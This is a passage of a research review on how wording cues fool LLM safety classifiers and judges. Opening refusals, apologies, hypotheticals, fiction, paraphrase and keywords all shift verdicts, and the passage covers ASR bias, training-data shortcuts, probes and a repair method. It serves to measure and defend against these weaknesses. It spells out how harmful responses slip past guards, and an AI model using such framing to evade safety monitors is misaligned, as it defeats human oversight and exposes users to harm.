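| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.6 | 42.3 | 9.7 |
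| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.5 | 54.6 | 11.5 |

Plain paraphrases flipped the verdicts on between 36% and 75% of the responses that the guards had confidently classified as unsafe.

These percentages probably come from very few responses. Pinneri and Louizos don't give the group sizes, but the rates match simple fractions. Three of the six are exactly 50.00%, 60.00% and 75.00%, and the others fit 5 out of 14, 7 out of 18 and 17 out of 32. The true counts could be multiples of these, but groups of several hundred would be unlikely to give such round numbers. If the rate for the smaller Granite Guardian is 5 out of 14, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 65%. The differences between guards in this column therefore mean very little.

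The definition of a flip also raises the rate, since it takes only one paraphrase crossing the threshold. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of crossing it, a set of ten would contain at least one flip about 40% of the time. One flip is also enough for DFR@3, but it always uses three cues.

This test has no human harm labels, so some of the originals that the guards confidently scored as unsafe may have been harmless. In those cases, the paraphrase corrected a false alarm. The guards scored nearly everything in this collection as safe, so the few low scores are the most likely to include mistakes, and some of them would probably move closer to the rest when the guards scored a paraphrase.

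### Whether the paraphrases kept the meaning

The same small model that wrote the paraphrases also checked whether they kept the original meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs it accepted, people had rated 64% as very similar. Keeping only its most confident answers raised this to 92%, but it then found only 6.5% of the very similar pairs. It was probably more accurate on real paraphrases, because only about a quarter of the pairs in this benchmark were close in meaning.

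Some of the published examples for the larger Llama Guard 3 are doubtful because the paraphrase changes what the text implies. In one, an instruction to let nobody in becomes an instruction to prevent *unauthorised* access, and the safety score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. A person might well judge those two versions differently too. In another, a demand to shut people with mental disabilities away from society becomes a recommendation to separate them for their own protection, and the score rises from 0.26 to 0.87. That paraphrase still expresses a harmful idea in softer language, so it is more convincing evidence that the guard reacts to tone.

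Refusals give clearer evidence because two ways of declining a request are equally safe. Pinneri and Louizos report that one guard gave a simple apologetic refusal a score of 0.98 and a refusal that mentions unsafe conversations 0.41. The second score is a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues rarely saw false alarms when they added a sentence naming dangerous topics to refusals, so this pair may be unusual.

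The larger Llama Guard 3 gave each of 19 human-written alternatives to a standard refusal an average score above 0.95 over many requests. For 12 of them, however, the score fell more than 0.9 below the standard refusal's on at least one request. The guard was almost always right but occasionally badly wrong, and which wording failed depended on what the user had asked.

### Style can push verdicts either way

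The showy styles, such as pirate speech and Victorian melodrama, had their largest effect on responses that the guards had considered safe. They changed the verdict on between 6.5% and 49.4% of these, while plain paraphrases changed it on fewer than 1%. Most of the guards were therefore much more likely to flag a harmless response when it was rewritten in a showy style.

Stories had the opposite effect, making three of the four classifiers more lenient. ShieldGemma 9B, which was in both experiments, missed 10 more harmful responses when they were rewritten as stories, but it also changed its verdict to unsafe on 9.7% of the responses it had confidently rated safe when their style became showy. An unfamiliar style seems to make a classifier more lenient in some cases and stricter in others, probably depending on what the classifier learned to associate with that style and whether the response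 gives instructions or makes a remark about a group of people.

Llama Guard 3 8B also appears in both tests. Its verdicts were the steadiest of any classifier's on stories, but paraphrases flipped half of the verdicts in which it was confident that a response was unsafe. The paraphrase test had several chances to flip each verdict and may have included only a handful of these responses, which may explain most of the difference. The tests also used different material. JailbreakBench responses answer openly harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3 caught 48 of the 50 originals, whereas the hate speech material includes many remarks whose harm depends on wording.

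### Stories that chatbots write themselves

People who want fiction usually ask for it, so the classifier receives a request for a story followed by a story. In the Dynamo AI experiment, the benchmark paired each response with a plainly worded harmful task, so the classifiers presumably received a direct request followed by an answer in an unexpected form. HarmBench's classifier, which decides whether a response carries out a described behaviour, might treat this mismatch as evidence that the chatbot avoided the task. When the user asks for fiction, the mismatch disappears, but the request itself presents the content as fiction, which could also make the classifier more lenient.

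There is little evidence from such exchanges. In *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud platforms. It used 123 JailbreakBench prompts, some involving role-play, that had previously produced harmful responses. With every filter at its strictest setting, the platforms' response filters blocked responses to two, one and none of the prompts.

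These numbers don't show what share of harmful responses the filters missed, because that would require a count of the harmful responses that the chatbot actually produced. The chatbot behind all three platforms often refused on its own, and a filter has no reason to block a refusal. Unit 42 does say that the response filters sometimes let harmful content through, and it names role-play as one of the tactics that got past the filters on *users' prompts*. It doesn't measure how often a response filter failed because the response was fictional. The tests also date from before 10 March 2025, and the company sells competing security products.

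The evidence that fiction misleads response-harm classifiers therefore comes mainly from the Dynamo AI experiment, which used 50 harmful responses and one set of machine-written stories. The effect on HarmBench's classifier is large enough to take seriously, and the effect on ShieldGemma probably is too. But all four classifiers date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a general chat model or a guard that reasons before it answers. It is unknown how GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard would judge the same stories, and it is hard to guess because they react differently from one another to refusals and disclaimers.

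## Effects on comparisons between models

Safety testers often compare chatbots, for example to learn whether a new version is safer than the old one. Most use the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a response the classifier labels harmful.

### How a frame could bias an attack success rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the effect of the classifier's errors in a formula. If α is the true share of harmful responses, then on average

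ASR = recall × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If the classifier has the same recall and false positive rate (FPR) on two chatbots, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by (recall − FPR). The errors shrink the gap but don't reverse it, as long as recall is higher than the FPR.

The comparison fails when the classifier makes different errors on different chatbots. In an example that Chouldechova and colleagues constructed, two chatbots both respond harmfully half the time, and the classifier is 80% accurate on each. But it flags 46% of one chatbot's responses as harmful and 60% of the other's. These figures imply a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% for the first chatbot, and 90% and 30% for the second.

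If one chatbot uses a frame more than another, their scores could differ even when they respond harmfully equally often. GPT-4o-mini, with the general grading prompt, caught 97% of unedited harmful responses but only 78% when a refusal and a hypothetical came first. Suppose two chatbots respond harmfully to half of all requests, and only one of them always opens its harmful responses this way. Ignoring false alarms, that chatbot would score about 39% and the other about 48%. If it used this opening in only a fifth of its harmful responses, the gap would be about two points. The absolute gap is also smaller for chatbots that rarely respond harmfully. With a true rate of 2%, a chatbot that always used the opening would score about 1.6%, and one that never did would score about 1.9%.

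Real chatbots do produce mixed responses, which open with a caution and then give substantive guidance. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), which compares chatbots before and after a procedure that removes their refusals, lists such responses among the typical cases that judges get wrong. That comes from a check on only ten prompts, and it doesn't show how often each chatbot responds this way, which is needed to estimate the bias.

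Some evidence suggests that classifiers make different errors on different chatbots. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who noticed that two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm but rarely did so with other models. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a Gemini judge and GPT-4o both rated 40% of Claude 4.5 Opus's responses safe, but the Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe and GPT-4o only 18%. The paper attributes this difference to the Gemini judge favouring its own model family. The audit covered 150 responses, so the difference is at most 12 responses, and GPT-4o could be the judge in error.

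### Choosing the safer of two responses

*Safer or Luckier?*, by Hongyu Chen and Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant of the AI company Cohere, is the most direct test of how cues affect comparisons. Their 11 LLM judges each read a request and two responses, then chose the safer response or called a tie. Five chat models wrote the 2,303 pairs of responses, and trained annotators labelled which response in each pair was safer. Half of the pairs concern child sexual abuse material, and the rest cover sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm.

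In one test, the judge compared a response with an edited copy. Some edits added an apology that also declined the request, an invented source, or a closing offer of further help. Others reworded the response at greater length. The correct answer was always a tie. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant report the net win rate, the percentage of comparisons the edited copy won minus the percentage it lost, averaged over both orders of presentation.

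The other test is closer to practice. The judge compared responses from two different models, then compared them again after all of one model's responses had received the same edit. Each model was edited in turn, and the measure is the average change in the edited model's win rate.

The table gives the results for the apology in both tests, the change in win rate for the invented source, and how often each judge agreed with the human annotators on unedited pairs.

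| LLM judge | Apology: net win rate against own copy | Apology: change in model's win rate | Invented source: change in model's win rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −3 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −7 | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76 | 12 | −5 | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −5 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 0 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | −1 | 66% |
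| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | 0 | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | −5 | 65% |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | −5 | 68% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | −1 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −8 | 62% |

GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time. This overstates the problem, because even a very slight preference can decide every comparison between otherwise identical responses. A person might also judge a response that disowns its content to be marginally safer, but nobody asked the annotators about the edited copies. The changes in win rate, which better reflect the practical effect, are much smaller, presumably because many pairs differ enough in substance that an apology doesn't matter.

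A 15-point shift is still large enough to make a model that won 45% of its comparisons appear to win 60%, and so look like the safer of the two. But that shift comes from adding an apology to every response from one model and none from the other. If one model apologised before complying in 30% of its responses and the other in 10%, the bias would be about three points, assuming it grows in proportion to the difference in apology rates.

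Even a three-point shift in win rate would exceed the random variation. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated the comparisons without any edits, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its choices, but no judge's overall win rates moved by more than 0.6 points. Random changes go in both directions and mostly cancel out over many pairs. An apology pushes nearly all of a judge's errors in one direction, so testing on more pairs doesn't remove the bias.

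The other edits had less effect. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant expected an invented source to help, but it lowered win rates, and they leave the reason open. The drop was largest with Command R as the judge, where the edited copy had a net win rate of −48 against the unedited one. Neither the offer of further help nor the longer rewording changed any model's win rate by more than two points.

Changing which response came first had a larger effect than the apology, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Testers can largely cancel the order effect by running each comparison in both orders, but there is no similarly simple fix for an apology that is part of the response.

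### Why agreement with people can hide the problem

Agreement with human labels, the usual way to validate a judge, was a poor predictor of robustness to apologies in this experiment. Llama 3 70B agreed with people most often but still strongly favoured apologies, while Command R Plus tied for the lowest agreement and hardly reacted to them. Across the 11 judges, the correlation calculated from the published tables between agreement and the size of the apology's effect on win rates is only about 0.14.

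A classifier can agree with annotators without assessing harm, because apologies and real safety usually occur together. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ask readers to imagine a labelled dataset in which 80% of the safe responses contain an apology. Suppose it consists of 100 pairs, and in 80 of them only the safer response apologises. A program that picked the apology in those pairs and guessed on the other 20 would agree with the annotators about 90% of the time. Only pairs in which the *harmful* response apologises can reveal this flaw, and ordinary datasets contain few of them.

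Some disagreements between the judges and annotators may also be about quality rather than safety. When two responses were equally safe, annotators were encouraged to choose the better-written or more useful one, but the judges were told to declare a tie. This would lower every judge's agreement score and could make the differences between judges harder to see.

### Panels of judges

If judges have different biases, a majority vote might cancel them out. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three panels: the larger model from each family, the smaller model from each family, and a hand-picked trio of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. All three panels agreed with people 70% or 71% of the time, about as often as the best single judges. The trio was the least affected by the edits, but apologies and the order of the responses still affected its judgments.

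The trio's weakness with apologies is unsurprising, because Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet both favour them and outvote Command R Plus whenever they agree. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant paired those two partly because they have opposite order biases. Only Command R was clearly biased against apologies, and it was a poor judge in other ways. The trio's result is probably also slightly inflated, because Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant selected the trio using results from the same tests on which they evaluated it.

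Shared errors limit panels on other tasks too. If a panel has k judges and the average correlation between their errors is r, its votes are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), on a task unrelated to safety, r was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. Nor does a variety of models guarantee independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors of its ten judges, which were worth 3.51.

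A majority vote can also conceal a real disagreement about what counts as harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges on responses to requests for automated decisions and for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges were much more lenient. A majority vote would discard Haiku's stricter policy without anyone deciding whether it was right.

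### Ranking four chatbots

Zhou and colleagues tested whether framing could change a safety ranking. They used equal numbers of responses from four chatbots, so they could rank the chatbots by each classifier's verdicts. They then resampled each chatbot's responses 2,000 times and counted how often the same chatbot ranked safest. The table shows the results before they added any frames.

| Classifier | Ranked safest | Ranked least safe | Same safest chatbot after resampling |
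|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | Vicuna | GPT-4 | 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini, short prompt | GPT-4 | Vicuna | 53% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | 39% |
| Qwen-Plus | Llama-2 | Vicuna | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama-2 | Vicuna | 68% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | 85% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Llama-2 | Vicuna | 98% |

Each of the four chatbots ranked safest according to at least one classifier. With GPT-4o-mini as the classifier, changing only the prompt moved Vicuna from safest to least safe. The order also changed in some cases when frames were added, but Zhou and colleagues did not attribute these changes to the frames because most of the rankings were already this unstable.

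All eight classifiers gave the same verdict on only 55.5% of the unedited responses, but this figure overstates the disagreement because much of it comes from the keyword baseline. Keyword matching and GPT-4o-mini with the short prompt agreed on 59.9%, and all eight classifiers can't agree more often than any two of them do. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini agreed on 94.2%.

The set was poorly suited to ranking chatbots. The harmful rates that Zhou and colleagues report for the LLM judges, between 93% and 100%, are consistent with counting only the 75 or so responses per chatbot that the benchmark labels harmful. If so, the true rate for all four chatbots is 100%, apart from labelling mistakes, and the chatbot ranked safest is the one whose harmful responses the classifier missed most often. For example, GPT-4o-mini ranked Vicuna safest because it missed about five of Vicuna's harmful responses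 and none of GPT-3.5's.

The same frame can affect a classifier's recall unequally across chatbots. With GPT-4o-mini as the classifier, adding the refusal and hypothetical flipped far more verdicts on Vicuna's responses than on GPT-3.5's. If every harmful response had that frame, GPT-3.5's score would fall from 100% to roughly 92%, and Vicuna's from 93% to roughly 57%. The four chatbots would stay in the same order, but the gap between these two would be about five times as large, even though the added words were the same.

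### What this means for published rates

Zhou and colleagues cite Chouldechova and colleagues as arguing that most comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) between papers are invalid because judge error dominates the reported differences. This overstates the original claim, which is that ASR comparisons often fail to support the conclusions drawn from them. Judge error is only one of the reasons Chouldechova and colleagues give.

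Two success rates may also measure different things. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival, but their method had 392 attempts at each request, while the rival's score came from a single final response. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so even a perfect classifier would not make the two rates comparable. Some test sets also include requests that aren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

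Chouldechova and colleagues are right that equal overall accuracy isn't enough for a fair comparison, since this follows from arithmetic alone. However, they don't show how large the bias usually is. Other work suggests that big differences between chatbots remain when the judge changes, but small ones often don't. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge model 12 differently worded prompts with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Yet with almost every prompt, DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe of the six chatbots and MiniMax M2 as the safest, while the order of those in between changed frequently.

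*KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety benchmark, shows the same pattern for the choice of judge. On one of its subsets, the average ASR of 12 chatbots was 33.1% when GPT-5 nano judged the responses and 24.0% when a Qwen3 model did, but the most and least vulnerable chatbots were the same. Neither experiment tested framing. Their results are reassuring about comparisons where all chatbots use a frame to a similar degree, but less so where one chatbot uses it heavily.

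*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) suggests correcting a measured attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which roughly removes false alarms. This helps with classifiers that flag too much, but it doesn't account for harmful responses that a classifier misses because of refusals or claimed purposes. When *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) applied the same correction, the attack method with the highest apparent success rate in one comparison fell to the lowest. Its human annotators saw only responses that an automatic judge had flagged, so the audit can't detect harmful responses that the judge missed because of their framing.

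A fuller correction, described in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), rearranges the formula for the ASR:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

The researcher estimates recall and FPR from a sample with human labels. Using the same sample for several chatbots saves a lot of labelling, but it assumes that the judge has the same error rates on all of them. In the constructed example with scores of 46% and 60%, pooling the two chatbots would give a recall of 83% and an FPR of 23%. The "corrected" rates would be 38% and 62%, which widens a spurious gap from 14 points to 23. Separate estimates for each chatbot would give the right answer, 50% for both. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each chatbot and attack method.

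That requires human labels for every chatbot in the comparison. Zhou and colleagues propose an easier check, which is to add a fixed set of frames to the responses, score them again and publish the flip rate beside the ASR. The flip rate would show readers that a judge is sensitive to framing, but researchers can't use it to correct the ranking unless they also measure how often each chatbot uses such frames unprompted.

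## What the training data and the classifiers' internals show

Adding a single refusal sentence to a text changes some guards' verdicts. The insertion tests don't show how those guards came to treat the sentence as a sign of safety. Feng and colleagues think the guards learned a shortcut from their training data, where refusal sentences predict the label without determining it.

The idea of shortcut learning is older than guard models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. One of its examples is an image classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them, so it fails on a cow on a beach. Another classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise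 the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

A classifier can fit its training set with a shortcut instead of the intended rule, and both can score well on an ordinary test set because its examples come from the same source. WildGuardTest, for example, comes from the same project as WildGuard's training data and shares its harm categories, so a good score there doesn't show which kind of rule the classifier learned. To tell the two apart, researchers need examples in which the shortcut feature doesn't predict the label. They can create these by inserting refusals into harmful responses, which remain harmful despite containing a refusal.

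### Refusal and harm labels in two training sets

To train these classifiers, developers often take safe responses from chat models with safety training, which mostly refuse harmful requests, and harmful responses from models without it. Refusals and safe labels therefore tend to occur together in the training data.

Feng and colleagues checked this in WildGuardMix, which was used to train WildGuard, and GR-Train, which was used to train GuardReasoner. Both datasets label refusal and harm separately. The table covers only responses to harmful requests.

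| Labels on the response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Compliance, unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix carry the unharmful label. In GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) carry the harmful one.

Training adjusts a model to match the labels, using any feature that helps. A rule that labelled every refusal unharmful and everything else harmful would be right on 89.2% of these WildGuardMix examples and 93.2% of the GR-Train ones. A guard has to learn more than this rule to get the rest right, but in WildGuardMix the rest are all harmless compliances, so nothing in this part of the data would correct a guard that treated a refusal as proof of safety.

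The table counts refusal *labels*, but the shortcut concerns refusal *sentences*. WildGuard's developers told their test-set annotators to label a response that declines and then answers anyway as a compliance. If the training labels follow the same rule, harmful responses of that kind would be among the 8,341 harmful compliances, and their opening refusals would go uncounted. Some probably exist, since GPT-4 wrote extra training examples that comply while adding caveats. Feng and colleagues write that refusal expressions almost always accompany unharmful labels, which is likely, but the table doesn't show it. Searching the harmful compliances for refusal sentences would be an easy way to check.

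A smaller problem is that the GR-Train figure of 114 may be too low. GuardReasoner learns from written reasoning as well as labels, and the count leaves out examples whose reasoning contradicted the final label. Such contradictions seem easy to make when a response refuses and is also harmful.

### Whether the data explain which guards are sensitive

If the imbalance causes the shortcut, guards trained on these two sets should react most to inserted refusals, and they mostly do. Refusals inserted at the start of WildGuardTest responses flipped the verdicts of WildGuard and both GuardReasoner models at least 10.29 percentage points more often than neutral sentences inserted there. For the two NVIDIA guards, whose training data come from Aegis2, the difference was at most 1.38 points.

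The smaller Llama Guard 3 doesn't fit the pattern as well. Its difference is 13.48 points, larger than that of the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, and Meta hasn't released Llama Guard's training data. Alibaba hasn't published the make-up of Qwen3Guard's data either. Both training sets may have the same imbalance, since the method that produces it is common, but outsiders can't check.

The explanation for the NVIDIA guards also needs care, because Aegis2 ties refusals to safety too. Ghosh and colleagues set a labelling rule that a refusal should count as safe. Mistral-7B, which wrote the original responses, complied so often that refusals were scarce, so the team added 5,200 responses in which the chat model Gemma-2-27B avoids engaging with a harmful request. These gave the guards more examples of refusals labelled safe.

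The additions brought variety because Gemma followed several strategies, including refusing outright, offering other help, explaining the possible consequences and steering the conversation to a safer topic. Feng and colleagues suggest that this wider range of safe responses made stock refusals less dominant. That is plausible, since a guard that relied on a few stock phrases would misjudge safe responses that lack them. But this claim differs from the one about WildGuardMix, which depends on the absence of harmful refusals. Feng and colleagues publish no count of harmful refusals for Aegis2, and there may be hardly any.

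Familiar wording could also explain part of this pattern, since the three main cues may have appeared much less often in the training data of a guard trained on Gemma's more varied refusals than in WildGuard's.

The guards also differ in their base models, the general language models that developers started from. One comparison partly controls for this. Ghosh and colleagues trained a guard on Aegis2 from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is also the base of the larger Llama Guard 3. The NVIDIA guard of that size in the insertion tests appears to be the same model or a close relative. With refusals at the start of WildGuardTest responses, the NVIDIA guard and Llama Guard 3 were almost equally steady. Llama Guard 3 became much more sensitive when the refusal came at the end, especially on Aegis2 Test, and the NVIDIA guard did not. This suggests that the training data explains the difference, although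 a guard trained on Aegis2 has an advantage on Aegis2 Test.

The decisive experiment would train one base model twice, once on WildGuardMix alone and once with added harmful responses that contain refusals, and then test both versions on responses with refusals inserted. Feng and colleagues didn't retrain any guard. Ghosh and colleagues, who had a different aim, ran part of this experiment by training guards with and without the 5,200 additions. They report that the additions improved ordinary scores, but they didn't insert refusals into the test responses.

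Two studies of requests do compare models that share a base. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a chatbot's input. One defence, StruQ, trains the chatbot on labelled attacks, which often appear late in the input. Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. Llama 3 refused the second question 4% of the time before this training and 90% of the time after it. The trained model refused the first question only 6% of the time. So training on narrow examples can create a shortcut that the base model didn't have.

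The other study varied the training data and kept the guard the same. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, trained Qwen3Guard further on harmful requests, each in three wordings from indirect to blunt. Qwen3Guard then caught 98% of the requests that a chatbot was willing to answer, up from 24%, but it also raised more false alarms on harmless text. The same training without the extra wordings reached only 42%. Both studies make the training-data explanation more plausible, but neither tests responses that contain refusals.

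### Keywords in requests

Research on how classifiers judge users' requests has a longer record of finding shortcuts, mostly single words. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, ranked the words in guards' training data by local mutual information (LMI):

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here w is a word and y is a label, either safe or harmful. The fraction compares how common the label is among requests containing the word with how common it is overall. The term in front gives more weight to words that appear often with that label. In WildGuard's data, the five words or symbols most strongly tied to the safe label are all typical of questions, including the question mark. Harmful requests in that data are more often commands.

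Tasawong and colleagues then tested whether guards use these associations. They fed WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard meaningless lists of up to 100 words tied to the harmful label. Both guards rejected longer lists more often, but not when the words were random. The researchers also appended words tied to the safe label to 683 harmful requests, and both guards accepted more of the requests.

In that second test, NemoGuard wrongly accepted up to 135 of the requests and WildGuard up to 20. The guards' recall on the same benchmark implies that NemoGuard missed about 40 without the added words and WildGuard about 5, so the added words still increased NemoGuard's misses much more. NemoGuard was trained on Aegis2, the same data that seems to have made the NVIDIA guards less easily misled by refusals in responses. Varied safe responses may therefore have protected those guards against refusals but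 not against other cues.

Li and colleagues tested five commercial or open filters for prompt injection on 113 harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. The filters rejected between 11.5% and 87.6% of the prompts. They report that the trigger words raised the rejection rate by as much as 49.4 points, for a filter called LakeraGuard, but this compares the 113 prompts with a different collection. In a cleaner test, they removed the trigger words from the same prompts, and LakeraGuard's rate fell by 10.9 points. The rates for the other four filters fell by 0.9 to 30.1 points. The words clearly affect most of these filters, but by less than 49.4 points.

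Tasawong and colleagues also tried to subtract the effect of keywords from WildGuard's verdicts. They shuffled the words of each request, which destroys the meaning but keeps the keywords, ran WildGuard on the shuffled text, and subtracted part of that score from the original request's score. At full strength, correcting for words tied to the safe label raised average recall from 93.6% to 95.0% and lowered precision from 69.2% to 65.1%. Correcting for words tied to harm lowered recall to 86.3% and raised precision to 75.0%. Relying on keywords often gives the right verdict, so correcting for them removes some correct verdicts along with the wrong ones.

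### Probes and steering

A guard's output doesn't show what happens inside the guard. To look inside a model, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). If a probe can use a chatbot's activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, the chatbot might seem to represent harm itself.

Two studies suggest that these probes mostly pick up wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the training sources, but their accuracy often collapsed on other collections, in some cases to almost zero. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100% on the familiar sources. That score alone proves little about the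 probes, because a good rule and a crude one can both do well on an easy test.

Their next experiment is more convincing. GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent and kept the grammar, so that a question about making a weapon became a question about baking. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these copies as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the copies to break the pattern of the originals, the probes got between 83% and 100% right in the combinations Wang and colleagues tested, so most of their earlier verdicts had depended on phrasing.

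*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that removing highly predictive words lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe that had only lost information would also score about 0.5. These probes instead ranked nearly every pair backwards, so the remaining words must have pushed their scores in the wrong direction. The probes depended on wording, but the size of the drop also reflects how the removal changed the text.

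A probe can show that a model's activations contain a feature, but not that the model uses it. Karne tested this directly in Qwen3Guard. He calculated the average difference in the guard's activations between indirect and blunt wordings of harmful requests, then added it to the activations for indirect requests without changing the text. This raised the share of requests Qwen3Guard flagged from 26% to 100% among the indirect requests that the target chatbot answers.

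Some of that effect could have come from the guard treating the blunt version as more harmful for good reasons. But about half of it remained after Karne removed the part of the difference that lay along the guard's harm direction, the direction in its activations that best separates harmful from harmless requests. A difference calculated only between blunt and indirect *harmless* requests worked nearly as well. Bluntness alone can therefore change this guard's verdict on a request.

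### What carries over to responses

The general mechanism should carry over to responses, because developers train these guards on labelled text, and training can exploit any surface feature that correlates with the label. The studies' shared method also carries over. It either keeps the harm fixed while changing the cue, or keeps the cue fixed while changing the harm. Tests of the second kind are mostly missing for responses. A good one would pair a harmful answer that contains a refusal with a genuine refusal that uses much of the same vocabulary.

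The effect sizes don't carry over to guards that judge responses. Tasawong and colleagues say that response classification needs its own study. Probes are also much simpler than guards, because training a probe only fits a small classifier to an unchanged model, while training a guard changes the model itself. The tests of refusal fragments on WildGuard suggested that individual words may also matter less in responses.

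Most of the shortcuts in the prompt-injection and probe studies make a filter reject harmless text, whereas a refusal in a response makes a guard accept harmful text. An ordinary check for overblocking would miss the second kind of error.

### Two complementary masks

Feng and colleagues also looked for the parts of each guard that produce the flips. Each layer of a guard model contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and neurons, which process each token separately. Every head and neuron adds its output to a running total that later layers use. Researchers can set a head's or neuron's output to zero to test what the guard does without it.

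They adapted a method called SafeSeek, which learns which components to remove. A mask, M, assigns each head and neuron a gate of 1 (keep) or 0 (remove), and the complementary mask, 1 − M, reverses every gate. Each mask gives a partial copy of the guard. The aim is for the copy under M to behave like the original guard on ordinary text, and for the copy under 1 − M to reproduce the mistake that a refusal causes.

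The examples come from WildGuard's training data. For each guard, Feng and colleagues put the three main refusal cues at the start of every harmful response in that data and kept the cases where the verdict flipped to unharmful. They sampled 300 of these flips and added 75 ordinary refusals and 75 ordinary compliances, using the original guard's outputs as the correct answers. Qwen3Guard 8B's verdicts flipped so rarely that its set had only 248 examples.

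The method then looks for gates that make the following loss as small as possible:

L = 10 × L_normal(M) + 1 × L_flip(1 − M) + 10 × L_size

L_normal is large if the copy under M departs from the original guard's outputs on the ordinary examples. L_flip is large if the copy under 1 − M does not reproduce the mistaken outputs on the responses with refusals. L_size is the average share of components assigned to 1 − M, calculated separately for heads and neurons. It is included so that the search removes only a few components.

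A gate that must be 0 or 1 is hard to train because a tiny adjustment usually changes nothing. The method therefore stores a continuous number t for each gate, maps t to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, and rounds the result when the guard runs. During training, it uses the unrounded value to work out which way to adjust t. The guard's own weights stay fixed.

GuardReasoner needed a different set-up because it writes out its reasoning before the label. Its reasoning would differ between a response with a refusal and one without for many reasons besides the flipped verdict. Feng and colleagues therefore found responses where one refusal cue flipped the verdict and another didn't. They used the reasoning from the unflipped case as the correct output and the reasoning from the flipped case as the mistake.

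Finally, they set the weights of the components in 1 − M permanently to zero. This took a few hours on a single graphics processor for each guard, and the edited guard needs no extra computation to run. The masks removed between 0.7% and 8.6% of components.

### Results and the cost in false alarms

They applied the method to seven guards and left out the two NVIDIA ones, which had little sensitivity to remove. With refusals at the start of WildGuardTest responses, the average DFR@3 fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. It fell by similar proportions on Aegis2 Test (20.35% to 4.14%) and BeaverTails (17.00% to 4.00%).

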